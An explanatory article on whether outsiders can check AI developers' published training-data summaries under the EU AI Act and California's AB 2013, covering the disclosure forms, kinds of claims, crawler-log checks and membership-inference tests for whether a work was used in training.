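# Can outsiders verify what AI developers disclose about their training data?

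## What the disclosure laws require and what an outsider would have to check

Training-data disclosure means that an AI developer publishes a description of the material it used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and California has required similar documentation since January 2026. Authors, publishers and artists want these summaries so they can learn whether developers used their work. Privacy regulators, researchers and rival companies also have reasons to read them.

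Under both laws, the developer describes its own training data. Outsiders usually have no copy of that data to check the description against. An outsider here is anyone who does not work for the developer, including regulators and appointed auditors. The finished model does not contain a list of its training data either, because of how developers train such models.

### How a developer trains a language model

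A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes some text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are pieces of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is mostly multiplication and addition using billions of stored numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless.

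Training adjusts a model's weights. In pre-training, the first and usually longest phase, the developer runs a very large collection of text through the model, much of it web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gives "Budapest" a probability of 0.02 after "The capital of Hungary is", the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If that probability rises to 0.03, the loss falls to about 3.5. For each weight, the software works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a tiny amount in the direction that lowers it. It processes many passages at a time, and a large training run covers trillions of tokens.

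After pre-training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same weights using smaller sets of more carefully chosen material: example conversations, human judgements about which of two answers is better, problems whose answers software can check, and often text produced by another AI model. Throughout training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to resume from after a crash or to compare versions. The model that the public uses is one of these checkpoints.

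Nobody can run this process backwards. In its simplest form, the weights after *T* steps are

w_T = w_0 − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

where w_0 stands for the random starting weights, η for the size of the step, and g_t for the slopes that the software computed from batch *t*. Someone who holds the finished weights has only the total. Many different series of batches could add up to much the same total, as a restaurant bill of €84 could stand for many different dinners. Each g_t also depends on the weights at that moment, so the order of the texts leaves its mark as well.

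A second obstacle is that a model is too small to hold a copy of its training data. For example, a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, at roughly four characters each, the text takes up about 40 terabytes, or 2,500 times as much. Models do memorise some passages, typically ones that occurred many times in the data, and most tests from outside depend on this memorisation.

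A model's abilities are also weak evidence of what it was trained on. A model that summarises a novel correctly may have trained on the novel, on reviews and study guides, or on the output of another model trained on the novel.

### The European Union's duty to publish a summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models ("providers" in the Act) to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can serve many different tasks. Developers must write the summary using a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Developers who give their models away under open-source licences are not exempt.

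According to Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding articles, the summary should make training data more transparent and help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. Under the same recital, the AI Office should respect trade secrets, and the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The form is a compromise between rightsholders, who would like to know whether a particular book was used, and developers, who would like to keep their training recipes secret. It does not require developers to disclose whether they used a particular book.

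The Commission published the form on 24 July 2025, together with 34 paragraphs of guidance, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three parts:

1. General information: who the developer is, which model or versions the summary covers, which kinds of content (text, images, audio, video) the training data contained, how much of each within very broad ranges, the latest date of collection, and the languages.
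2. Data sources: publicly available datasets, private datasets from third parties, material that the developer's own crawlers copied from websites, data from users, synthetic data (the output of other AI models), and anything else. The developer must name only the datasets and web domains above certain size thresholds, and may describe the rest in general terms.
3. Data processing: how the developer respected opt-outs, and how it removed illegal content. The opt-outs rest on EU copyright law, which permits automated analysis of works unless the rightsholder has reserved that right.

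The summary covers every stage from pre-training to post-training, and includes data with and without legal protection. It need not cover documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model also learns from them. Developers report data sizes after filtering, so the total excludes text they collected and then discarded. The Commission deliberately does not require the form to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. For web domains missing from the summary, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a given site and trained on it.

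Since 2 August 2025, a developer that brings a new model to the EU market has had to publish the summary by the day of release. The deadline for models already on the market before that date is 2 August 2027, and a developer that cannot recover some of the information by then must state and justify the gap. The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal letters to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

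Many developers delayed publishing summaries of their training content. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. On 7 August, days after enforcement began, their research group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, counted 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 other models that, in the group's preliminary view, should have a summary but do not. The tracker gives each summary separate grades for transparency and usefulness. One evaluator scores the summary against up to 242 criteria and a second reviews the scores,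 but neither compares the summary with the training data, so a well-written but false summary could earn an A.

Under paragraph 26 of the European Commission's notice, the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, and it can impose fines if not. But it will supervise the duty "without performing a work-by-work assessment", and without checking whether the developer used specific content for training. This limit restates Recital 108 of the Act, so the office could not remove it by rewriting its guidance. A novelist who suspects that a developer left her books out of its disclosure cannot expect the regulator to look for them. The notice directs people in her position to mediation and the courts. Developers should report "in good faith and in an accurate and comprehensive manner".

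### California's twelve items

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is much shorter and comes with no form. Since 1 January 2026 it has required the developer of a generative AI system to post documentation about its training data on its own website, and to do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The duty reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. It exempts systems that serve only security or the operation of aircraft, and military or national-security systems that only federal bodies can use. The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets with at least these twelve items:

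1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a general range will do;
4. the types of data points;
5. whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
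8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, that is, data about groups of consumers without their identities;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection is still going on;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The statute is wider than the European duty in one respect, because it counts testing and validating a system as part of training and so also covers data used only to measure a model. In most other respects it is looser. A developer could arguably answer items 5 to 8 and item 12 with a single word each. The law firm Goodwin, writing about xAI's lawsuit to overturn the statute, observed that nobody has issued guidance on how much detail a "high-level" summary needs. According to *Can California force AI companies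 to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether a developer trained on one of her drawings may get a source and a collection period to follow up, but the law does not expressly entitle her to a searchable list of works.

### Four kinds of claim

A completed summary contains several kinds of claims, and evidence that would settle one kind does not help settle another. Suppose a dinner guest with a nut allergy asks the host about the sauce. "There is butter in it" is an inclusion claim, a claim that a particular thing went in. "There are no nuts in it" and "there is nothing in it except butter, flour, eggs and milk" are completeness claims. "About a tenth of it is butter" is a quantity claim. "The eggs came from free-range hens" is a process claim, a claim about how an ingredient was obtained or treated.

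The guest can taste butter in the sauce. Failing to taste nuts proves little, since a spoonful of ground almonds might go unnoticed in a large pot. To be sure there were no nuts, the guest would have to know everything that went into the pot. Free-range and caged eggs may make the same sauce, so the guest would need the egg box or the receipt to tell which were used.

These differences can be expressed in terms of *D*, the data the developer actually used, and *S*, the data its summary describes. An inclusion claim is that everything in *S* is also in *D*. The strong form of a completeness claim is that everything in *D* is also in *S*, and the weaker form is that *D* contains nothing of some kind, such as personal information. A quantity claim gives the size of *D* or the share of it that came from some source. A process claim describes how items entered *D* or were dropped before reaching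 it, which may leave no trace in *D*.

| Kind of claim | In the EU form | In California's list |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | names of large public datasets | sources or owners of the datasets |
| Completeness | "No" against user data or synthetic data | all data is in the public domain; no personal information |
| Quantity | size range for text, images, audio and video | number of data points |
| Process | crawler behaviour, respect for opt-outs, removal of illegal content | purchase or licence, cleaning, period of collection |

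"This was used" is the easiest of these claims to establish, because one strong piece of evidence can be enough. If a model recites four pages of an unpublished diary, then the diary, or a copy of it, was in the training data. "Nothing else was used" is much harder to establish, because it covers every text in the world that the developer might have used, and no number of successful checks can rule them all out. But it is the easier claim to refute, since a single unlisted source disproves it, whereas an outsider can hardly show that a developer did not use a dataset it says it used. This is fairly convenient for critics, because the lies that would benefit a developer most are mostly omissions, and a critic can expose an omission by finding the missing source.

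An honest developer that wants to prove its disclosure is complete cannot do so just by opening its files. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a survey of unsolved technical questions in AI regulation, point out that showing a dataset contains no harmful or copyrighted material does not show that the model was trained without any, because the developer may have trained on a different dataset from the one it produced for inspection. The developer also needs evidence linking the dataset to the model. According to the survey, proving that a model was trained on a given dataset is an open problem, and so is proving that it was not.

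Inclusion claims are complicated by the fact that many texts exist in many copies. If a test shows that a certain news article was in the data, the developer may have taken it from the newspaper's site, from a public archive of web pages or from a blog that pasted it in. The article's presence therefore does not prove that the developer used a particular archive. It also does not by itself refute a process claim such as "our crawler respected the newspaper's opt-out", because the crawler may have skipped the newspaper's site and the developer may have got the article from another copy.

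### Three levels of access

How far an outsider gets with any of these claims depends on what the developer, or a court, lets them handle.

The first level is open to everyone. It consists of the published summary and ordinary queries, in which the outsider enters text and reads the model's output. Researchers call this black-box access. Some developers' programming interfaces also return token probabilities, which are much more useful than the text alone because the outsider can use them to compute the loss on a chosen passage. Reuel and colleagues note that companies often replace a hosted model without notice, after which outsiders can't repeat earlier tests.

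At the second level, the outsider has the weights. Anyone can reach this level when a developer publishes the weights, as Mistral and DeepSeek have done for many of their models. For models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, an outsider needs the company's consent or a legal order. With the weights, an outsider can calculate the probability of any text exactly, examine the intermediate steps of the calculation, train the model further, and repeat each measurement on the same version. But the weights do not contain the training data, and a developer can release the weights while keeping its datasets secret. The survey treats the space between the first two levels as a continuum and considers it an open question which kinds of audit become possible at which point.

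The third level is the developer's confidential records. These include the datasets, the programs that filtered them, the logs of the training run, the checkpoints, and the contracts and invoices for purchased data. An outsider can look directly at most of what process claims describe only in these records, since a licence agreement, for example, leaves no trace in a model's weights. Few outsiders get to see them, mainly regulators, experts in lawsuits and auditors whom the developer has agreed to admit, and even they see only the records that somebody chose to keep and hand over.

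### Two ways for a test to be wrong

At the first two levels the evidence is nearly always statistical, and a test can be wrong. It gives a false positive when it flags data that the developer did not use, and a false negative when it misses data that the developer did use. The false positive rate is the share of unused items that the test flags.

Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of the books it flags may not have been used in training. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 of its books against a model whose developer trained on 100 of them. If the test catches half of the books used and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it will correctly flag 50 books and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900. About two-thirds of the 149 flagged books will not have been used. With a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the same test would still correctly flag 50 books but wrongly flag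 only about one.

False negatives matter most for completeness claims, where an outsider hopes to learn something from a test that finds nothing. Suppose a developer states that it used none of a publisher's books, and a test that catches half of all used books flags none of them. If the developer used one book, the test had a 50% chance of missing it. If the developer used ten, and the test's errors are independent from book to book, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand. The result is therefore good evidence against wholesale copying of the publisher's books, but almost none against the use of a single title.

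## Reading a summary for statements that can be proved false

An outsider who has only the published summary can still ask what finding would prove each answer false. A single customer's chat in the training data would refute "We did not train on user data," but almost no finding would refute "Our data includes a wide variety of web content," which is true of nearly every language model. More demanding checks, such as querying the model or searching the developer's files, also cannot refute an answer that is compatible with every possible finding.

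### An invented developer and its pirated books

Suppose that Fennick, an invented company, trains a language model on 8 trillion tokens of text. Half of them come from publicly available datasets: 3.5 trillion from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages, and 500 billion from a handful of smaller datasets. One of the smaller datasets is a collection of pirated books that Fennick downloaded from a file-sharing network. After filtering, it contains 100 billion tokens, or about a million books at 100,000 tokens each. The other 4 trillion tokens come from pages that Fennick's own crawler copied, data the company bought, users' chats and the output of other AI models.

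Fennick now fills in the EU form and, for text, ticks the middle of three size bands, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. This quantity claim is weak because it would also be true if Fennick had used only 2 billion tokens. To refute it, an outsider would have to show that the total exceeded 10 trillion. Fennick could still dispute that, because developers only estimate the total and may leave out "dynamic" datasets.

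The bands also separate real developers poorly. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared the summaries of 11 models in July 2026. Six were in the top band and five in the middle one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro shared the top band with SmolLM3-3B, an open model with only 3 billion weights. The image-generation company Bria volunteered a figure, "up to 19.2 billion tokens", which is far easier to refute than a band that ends at 10 trillion.

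Next, Fennick has to list its large public datasets. The pirated books count as a public dataset, because the European Commission includes any collection that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, whether or not the contents are free of rights. But a developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data that the developer used in some modality, such as text or images. Fennick's threshold for text is

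0.03 × 4 trillion = 120 billion tokens,

or about 1.2 million books. Common Crawl is far above the threshold. The pirated collection, at 2.5 per cent of the public text, is below it, so Fennick may leave out its name.

Whether Fennick has to name a collection depends partly on luck. Size is measured after filtering, so a collection of 150 billion tokens counts as 100 billion once Fennick has removed duplicates and garbled scans. The threshold also changes with the total. If Fennick had used only 3 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 90 billion, and Fennick would have to name the collection. The Commission forbids developers to split a dataset to avoid naming it, but a developer that used 34 public datasets of equal size could leave them all unnamed without splitting any, because each would make up about 2.9 per cent of the total.

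It is therefore hard to prove that a list of large datasets is incomplete. If a researcher proved that Fennick trained on the pirated collection, she would still need to know how many tokens the collection contributed and how much public text Fennick used in all to show that Fennick should have named it. Fennick publishes neither figure. The size band helps a little. A developer in the middle band used at most 10 trillion tokens (dynamic datasets aside), so its threshold cannot be higher than 300 billion, and it must name any public text dataset larger than that. The top band has no upper limit, so it does not limit the threshold.

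Here are some other answers that Fennick could give about the same data:

| Fennick's answer | True? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Large public datasets: Common Crawl" | Yes | No other public dataset exceeds 120 billion tokens |
| "Other public datasets include fiction and non-fiction in several languages" | Yes | The sentence fits pirated novels and a library's scans of Jane Austen equally well |
| "We take measures to remove illegal content" | Yes | Fennick ran a filter for terrorist propaganda |
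| "Other public datasets consist of reference works and source code" | No | "Consist of" leaves no room for novels |
| "All books in the training data are licensed or out of copyright" | No | One pirated novel still under copyright refutes it |
| "We excluded known collections of pirated books" | No | Fennick downloaded one and trained on it |

Whether a summary can be proved false depends a lot on its wording. Saying that the training data "include" certain sources claims almost nothing, while saying that they "consist of" those sources claims a complete list, which a single unlisted novel could disprove. On the form, the Commission suggests that the description of smaller datasets "could include" whether they contain copyright-protected content, so Fennick may feel free to leave that out too. The AI Office could still object that a summary omitting a million pirated books is not "comprehensive",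 as the Commission says summaries should be. But that objection would be about how much Fennick should have written, since nobody could point to a false sentence.

### The same books in other fields

Fennick could have got the same million books in other ways, and what it must disclose depends on which it chose.

If Fennick's crawler had copied the books from a pirate website, they would count as scraped data. A developer has to list the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. If Fennick scraped 5 million domains, it would have to list 500,000, and a site that supplied 100 billion tokens would surely be among them. A small or medium-sized company has to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, but the pirate site would almost certainly make that list too. So Fennick may leave the collection unnamed if it downloaded the books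 as a package, but must name the site if it scraped them.

A list of domains would be the most useful part of a summary for outsiders, because a site owner could look up her own site. The European Commission still tells rightsholders in its *General FAQ* that they will receive one. But in the summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had found by 7 August 2026, no developer said which websites it had crawled. The Commission's own notice may have given developers an excuse, because it describes the list in one paragraph as a summary in "summarised narrative form" and in a footnote as a list of domain names.

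If Fennick had instead bought the books from a data broker that held no licence from the authors, they would be a private dataset. A developer names a private dataset only if it is already publicly known and otherwise describes it in general terms, so a rightsholder learns the name only after someone else has made it public. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, states that none of the private datasets in this category "are publicly known". This claim is unusually testable, because one broker's press release naming Google as a customer for a particular dataset could refute it.

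Finally, Fennick could have bought and scanned a million printed books. These would go under "other sources", which the developer describes in its own words. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has an entry of this kind: "A portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts." This is an inclusion claim, so it would be false only if Anthropic had used no physical texts. The entry leaves out how many texts there were, what they were and whom Anthropic acquired them from.

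### Licences, users and other models

For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer answers yes or no and ticks the modalities. "Yes, text" is true whether the licence covers one poem or a large publisher's whole catalogue, but finding a single training licence would prove a "No" false. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI instead added a third box to the form, "Other (see below)", and ticked it. It explained that its partnerships "may include" rights to display partners' content in its products and access to material that is not public, such as archives. That explanation could be true whether or not OpenAI has a training licence.

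The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on people's interactions with the AI model and one on data from the developer's other services, such as email or social media. A "No" to either is among the strongest statements in a summary. A developer that answers "Yes" must describe the services in general terms and tick the modalities, but need not give the number of users or the amount of data.

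A developer that used synthetic data must name the general-purpose models that generated it if they are on the market, and give some information about any others. This field interests rival companies because training on another model's output (distillation) is a cheap way to copy some of its abilities. "We used only our own models" would be a strong claim that the list is complete. OpenAI named GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, but wrote "including" before them and added that it also uses "third-party models", which it did not name.

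The process claims in the last part of the form are the hardest to prove false. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" automated filters, and Anthropic says its crawler respects site owners' instructions "where appropriate". If the crawler ignored a site owner's instructions, Anthropic can reply that respecting them was not appropriate in that case. OpenAI is more specific when it says it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data for domains known for persistent copyright infringement, using the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets "as a signal". Text that could only have come from a listed site would be evidence against this claim, but the phrase "as a signal" allows for OpenAI having kept some of those sites.

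### Who has published, and what they wrote

The simplest check is whether a developer has published a summary. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reported that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, in their model cards. The following month, Blankvoort and colleagues still found no summaries from the six best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI). The AI Accountability Lab now lists summaries from all six, as well as from Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

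The lab could not find summaries for some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several of IBM's Granite models. A missing summary is not always a breach, because one summary may cover several models if its content would be identical for each, and a model that is on the market only outside the EU needs none. But it is often unclear which models a summary covers. OpenAI says that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without defining the lifecycle.

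Dates are easy to check. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, when it already had to publish a summary by the day of release, but the first version of that summary is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI gives 11 December 2025 as the release date of GPT-5.2, and five weeks later the researchers had still found no summary from the company.

This is what four large developers wrote in some of the more informative fields:

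| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | over 10 trillion | over 10 trillion | over 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | none | none |
| Domains crawled | types of site | types of site, and endings such as .com | types of site | a link to a page about its crawlers |
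| Latest data | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Models behind synthetic data | three of its own named, others not | types of model only | Gemini 3 family, and unnamed internal models | none named |

The Meta column is from Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Meta's answer about large public datasets lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook", which are its own user data and belong in a different field. xAI's (2026) answer to the same question for Grok 4.5 begins by listing kinds of content: text, images, audio and audiovisual material.

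A developer that names Common Crawl as a source discloses little unless it also gives the version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, each with its own set of pages. The AI Accountability Lab noted that most developers who use it do not give the version. If they did, a newspaper could look up which of its articles were in that version, and so which ones the developer might have used.

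### What a score for "correctness" measures

Blankvoort and colleagues published the first systematic grading of these documents. An evaluator scores each of their 242 criteria as 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, and more important questions carry more weight. The criteria cover six dimensions, of which clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score.

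The summary of Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest of the five documents, with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's data sheet for Phi-4, which only resembled the required summary, scored lowest, with 33.3 and 24.5 per cent. Its answer to one yes-or-no question about data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and the section on user data was missing.

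The researchers define correctness as information being "accurate, validated, and reliable". They had no access to anyone's training data, so the score can reflect only whether the developer gave the right kind of answer in the right place and whether it conflicts with anything public. For example, the summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B scored 42 per cent for correctness on synthetic and other data, where the company had left out one field of the form and put its content in the next. That was a clerical error, and the information itself may have been true. AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-5.5's summary 87 per cent for correctness, although it lost points elsewhere for giving only high-level information, which is seldom incorrect.

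The scoring can also reward a false answer. If a developer answers "No" to a question, the evaluators rightly skip the follow-up fields, since there is nothing to describe. Apertus, SmolLM3-3B, Bria 3.2 and the Polish model Bielik all got 100 per cent for transparency on user data, and according to Maynard's comparison, their developers all reported using none. That may well be true. But a developer that lied about using its customers' chats would also get 100 per cent, while an honest one that answered "Yes" and described its services badly would lose points. The grades are useful for finding out which developers took the form seriously.

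### Answers that do not fit together

A reader can compare the answers within one summary. If two of them can't both be true, at least one is false, and the reader can tell this without access to the model. Outright contradictions are rare in the published summaries, but several pairs of answers fit together oddly.

OpenAI says the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra dates from "approximately March 2013" to May 2026, and the only crawler it names is GPTBot. March 2013 is more than two years before OpenAI existed. The company may have included older crawls by somebody else, or given the dates of the web pages instead of the dates of collection. But the form excludes ready-made public archives such as Common Crawl from this field, so if the early data came from another crawler working for OpenAI, OpenAI has left out its name.

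OpenAI also answered "No" to whether it used interactions with the AI model for training, and "Yes" to whether it used data from its other services, giving ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, as examples. Most people would call a conversation with ChatGPT an interaction with an AI model. The two answers are compatible if "the AI model" means GPT-6 Astra alone, which had no public users before its release. On that reading, almost every developer could answer "No" for a new model, and a ChatGPT user who looked only at the first question would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained on ChatGPT data. Anthropic and Meta answered "Yes" to both.

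Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, but says it collected data for the model until June. The summary is a second version, from July, so Meta may have trained the model further after release. Developers are supposed to say if training continues on new data in the same field as the collection dates, and Meta didn't. Meta also answered "No" to whether it used any other sources, a category that includes datasets the developer commissioned people to label. Elsewhere in the summary, it says that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated and enriched the data. Meta would have to clarify whether this enrichment included labelling.

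Google gives January 2025 as the "knowledge cut-off" in the field for the latest date of collection. But it also says that it generated synthetic data with the Gemini 3 family, which it released in November 2025. The most likely explanation is that a knowledge cut-off, the date up to which a model knows about events in the world, differs from the last date on which Google added training data. The document also covers models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google may have trained the later ones on the output of the earlier ones. An outsider can test a declared cut-off by asking the model about later events, but that would not reveal when Google last acquired data.

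In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic marked audio and video as "Not applicable" but listed the output of speech-to-text models under synthetic data, so some of the text probably began as speech. Both answers can be true, because a transcript is text. OpenAI also used transcripts, but it ticked the boxes for audio and video and said that transcripts represented part of the material. A podcaster comparing the two summaries might conclude that only OpenAI had used recordings, when the companies may just have filled in the form differently.

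Each of these pairs raises a question that a journalist could ask the developer, or that the AI Office could legally require it to answer, but none proves that the developer lied.

### Announcements and technical reports

Other public documents can also contradict a summary. A publisher's annual report may mention a deal with a developer that denies having licensed any data. The publisher would still need to say what the deal was for, because some agreements only let a chatbot display and link to articles. If Fennick answered "No" on licensing, a publisher's announcement that Fennick had paid for "training rights" would clearly contradict that answer, but an announcement of a "strategic partnership" would not be enough.

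Outsiders can also use announcements to check what a summary says about user data. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 Meta said it would train its models on the public posts and comments of adult users in the EU, and on people's conversations with its AI assistant. A "No" in the user-data section of the Muse Spark summary would have been hard to reconcile with this plan, but Meta answered "Yes" and named Facebook and Instagram. The check is not very demanding, because it only shows that two of Meta's own statements agree.

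A developer's own technical documents are even weaker evidence when they share their text with the summary. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* says data filtering includes "deduplication, honoring robots.txt, safety filtering", and the same words appear in the EU summary's section on opt-outs. This agreement adds no evidence, because Google evidently copied the passage. The one notable difference is that the model card says processing "involves, on a case-by-case basis" the removal of harmful content, while the summary says it "may also involve" it.

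A developer's other documents are sometimes easier to test than its EU summary. In its notice on model training, Anthropic says without qualification that ClaudeBot respects "Do Not Crawl" signals. Its EU summary adds the words "where appropriate", so a site owner with a complaint would do better to quote the notice.

Technical reports can contain numbers that the EU form leaves out, but those numbers do not always match the form's categories. Maynard found no EU summary for Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model's technical report puts its training data at about 15 trillion tokens of text and images combined. That figure is more precise than a size band, but readers cannot tell from it which band the text alone would fall into.

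### Crawler logs

A site owner also has evidence in her web server's log. For every request, the server normally records the time, the page, the IP address the request came from, and the user agent, a line of text that identifies the visiting program. OpenAI's training crawler gives its name as GPTBot, and Anthropic's as ClaudeBot.

An owner who wants to keep a crawler out puts instructions in a file called robots.txt at the top level of her site. For GPTBot, two lines are enough: `User-agent: GPTBot`, then `Disallow: /`, which puts every page off limits. Nothing enforces the file, and the crawler has to choose to obey it. OpenAI says that its crawler "is designed to respect" it, and the owner can check as follows:

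1. She finds the log entries that mention GPTBot.
2. She compares their IP addresses with the ones that OpenAI publishes. Anyone can write "GPTBot" in the user-agent line, and some programs do so to get past blocks, so entries from other addresses prove nothing.
3. She checks what her robots.txt contained on the day of each request. She should allow for a delay of a day or so after any change, as crawlers often keep a copy of the file.

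If genuine GPTBot requests for forbidden pages remain after that, she has good evidence against a process claim. Because the wording is "designed to respect", OpenAI could blame a handful of requests on a fault, but thousands over several months would be much harder to explain.

To check a crawling claim against server logs, a site owner needs the crawler's name, which the developer is supposed to give in the summary. OpenAI and Anthropic do, while Meta refers the reader to a web page that it may update. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported that Mistral had given no crawler names. The logs also have to go back far enough. Anthropic's crawled data for Claude Opus 5 starts in March 2024, and many sites delete their logs long before they are two years old.

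Google is a special case because publishers can't tell from their server logs whether it honours an opt-out from AI training. Its main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the search engine, and publishers can refuse to let Google train Gemini on those pages by adding a rule for "Google-Extended" to robots.txt. No crawler visits under that name, so a publisher who opts out will still see Googlebot in her logs. If Google then trained on the pages anyway, that would leave no trace on the publisher's server.

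Even if the crawler collects only for training, its visits do not prove that the developer trained on the page. The developer may have discarded the page as a duplicate or low-quality text, or saved it for a later model. A log entry is therefore decent evidence that the developer copied the page, but much weaker evidence of training on it. A lack of entries is even weaker evidence against training, since the developer may have used another copy of the text.

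Fennick's million pirated books would not appear in any author's log, because Fennick got them from strangers' computers over a file-sharing network and never had to visit a publisher's website. To find them, an outsider has to look for their traces in the model itself.

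## Testing whether a particular work was in the training data

Suppose a novelist suspects that Fennick trained on her book. She is right, because the book is in the pirated collection that Fennick left out of its summary. She has the text of her novel and can query the model, so she can try membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because they mostly study them as a threat to privacy.

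### The loss on a text, with and without training

Because training lowers the loss on each batch of text, a model that has trained on a page of the novel gives the words on that page slightly higher probabilities than it otherwise would have. The simplest test looks for this difference:

1. The novelist cuts her book into passages short enough for the model to process in one go.
2. For every token, she obtains the probability that the model gave it, and from that the loss.
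3. She averages the losses over the whole book.
4. If the average is below some threshold, she concludes that Fennick used the book.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. A formulaic romance might have a loss of 2.2 under a model whose developer never used it, while an experimental novel might still have a loss of 3.6 under a model trained on it. A single threshold would therefore mostly separate predictable books from unpredictable ones. The novelist needs to know what the loss on her book would have been if Fennick had left it out.

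She can estimate this with a reference model, a second language model whose developer did not train on her book. Her score is then

score = loss under the reference model − loss under Fennick's model.

The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, averaged per token. The ratio is how much more probable the text is under Fennick's model than under the reference model, so a positive score means that Fennick's model predicts the book better. But her model may just be better at fiction, and with only one reference model she can't tell whether a score of, say, 0.05 is unusual. It may also be hard to find out whether the reference model's developer used the book.

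A stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without. Suppose the loss on the novel averages 2.48 among the reference models trained with it and 2.50 among the others, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both groups. Fennick's model has a loss of 2.47. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve, that value is about 2.7 times as likely in the first group as in the second, which is weak evidence that Fennick used the novel.

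Since few people can afford to train reference models, researchers have also devised scores that don't need them. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with a standard program, a rough measure of how repetitive the text is. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least predictable tokens, such as an unusual surname, on the theory that a model is unlikely to predict these well unless it trained on the text.

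### Tests that need only the model's output

All of these scores require token probabilities, from the weights or a programming interface, but many popular models return only text.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such models that compares the model's writing with the original. The outsider gives the model the first half of a passage and asks it to write the rest 50 or 100 times. She then measures how much of the real second half each attempt covers with matching runs of words, and reduces the results to one score, such as the highest. If the score exceeds a threshold, she concludes that the developer trained the model on the passage. The test works better with more attempts.

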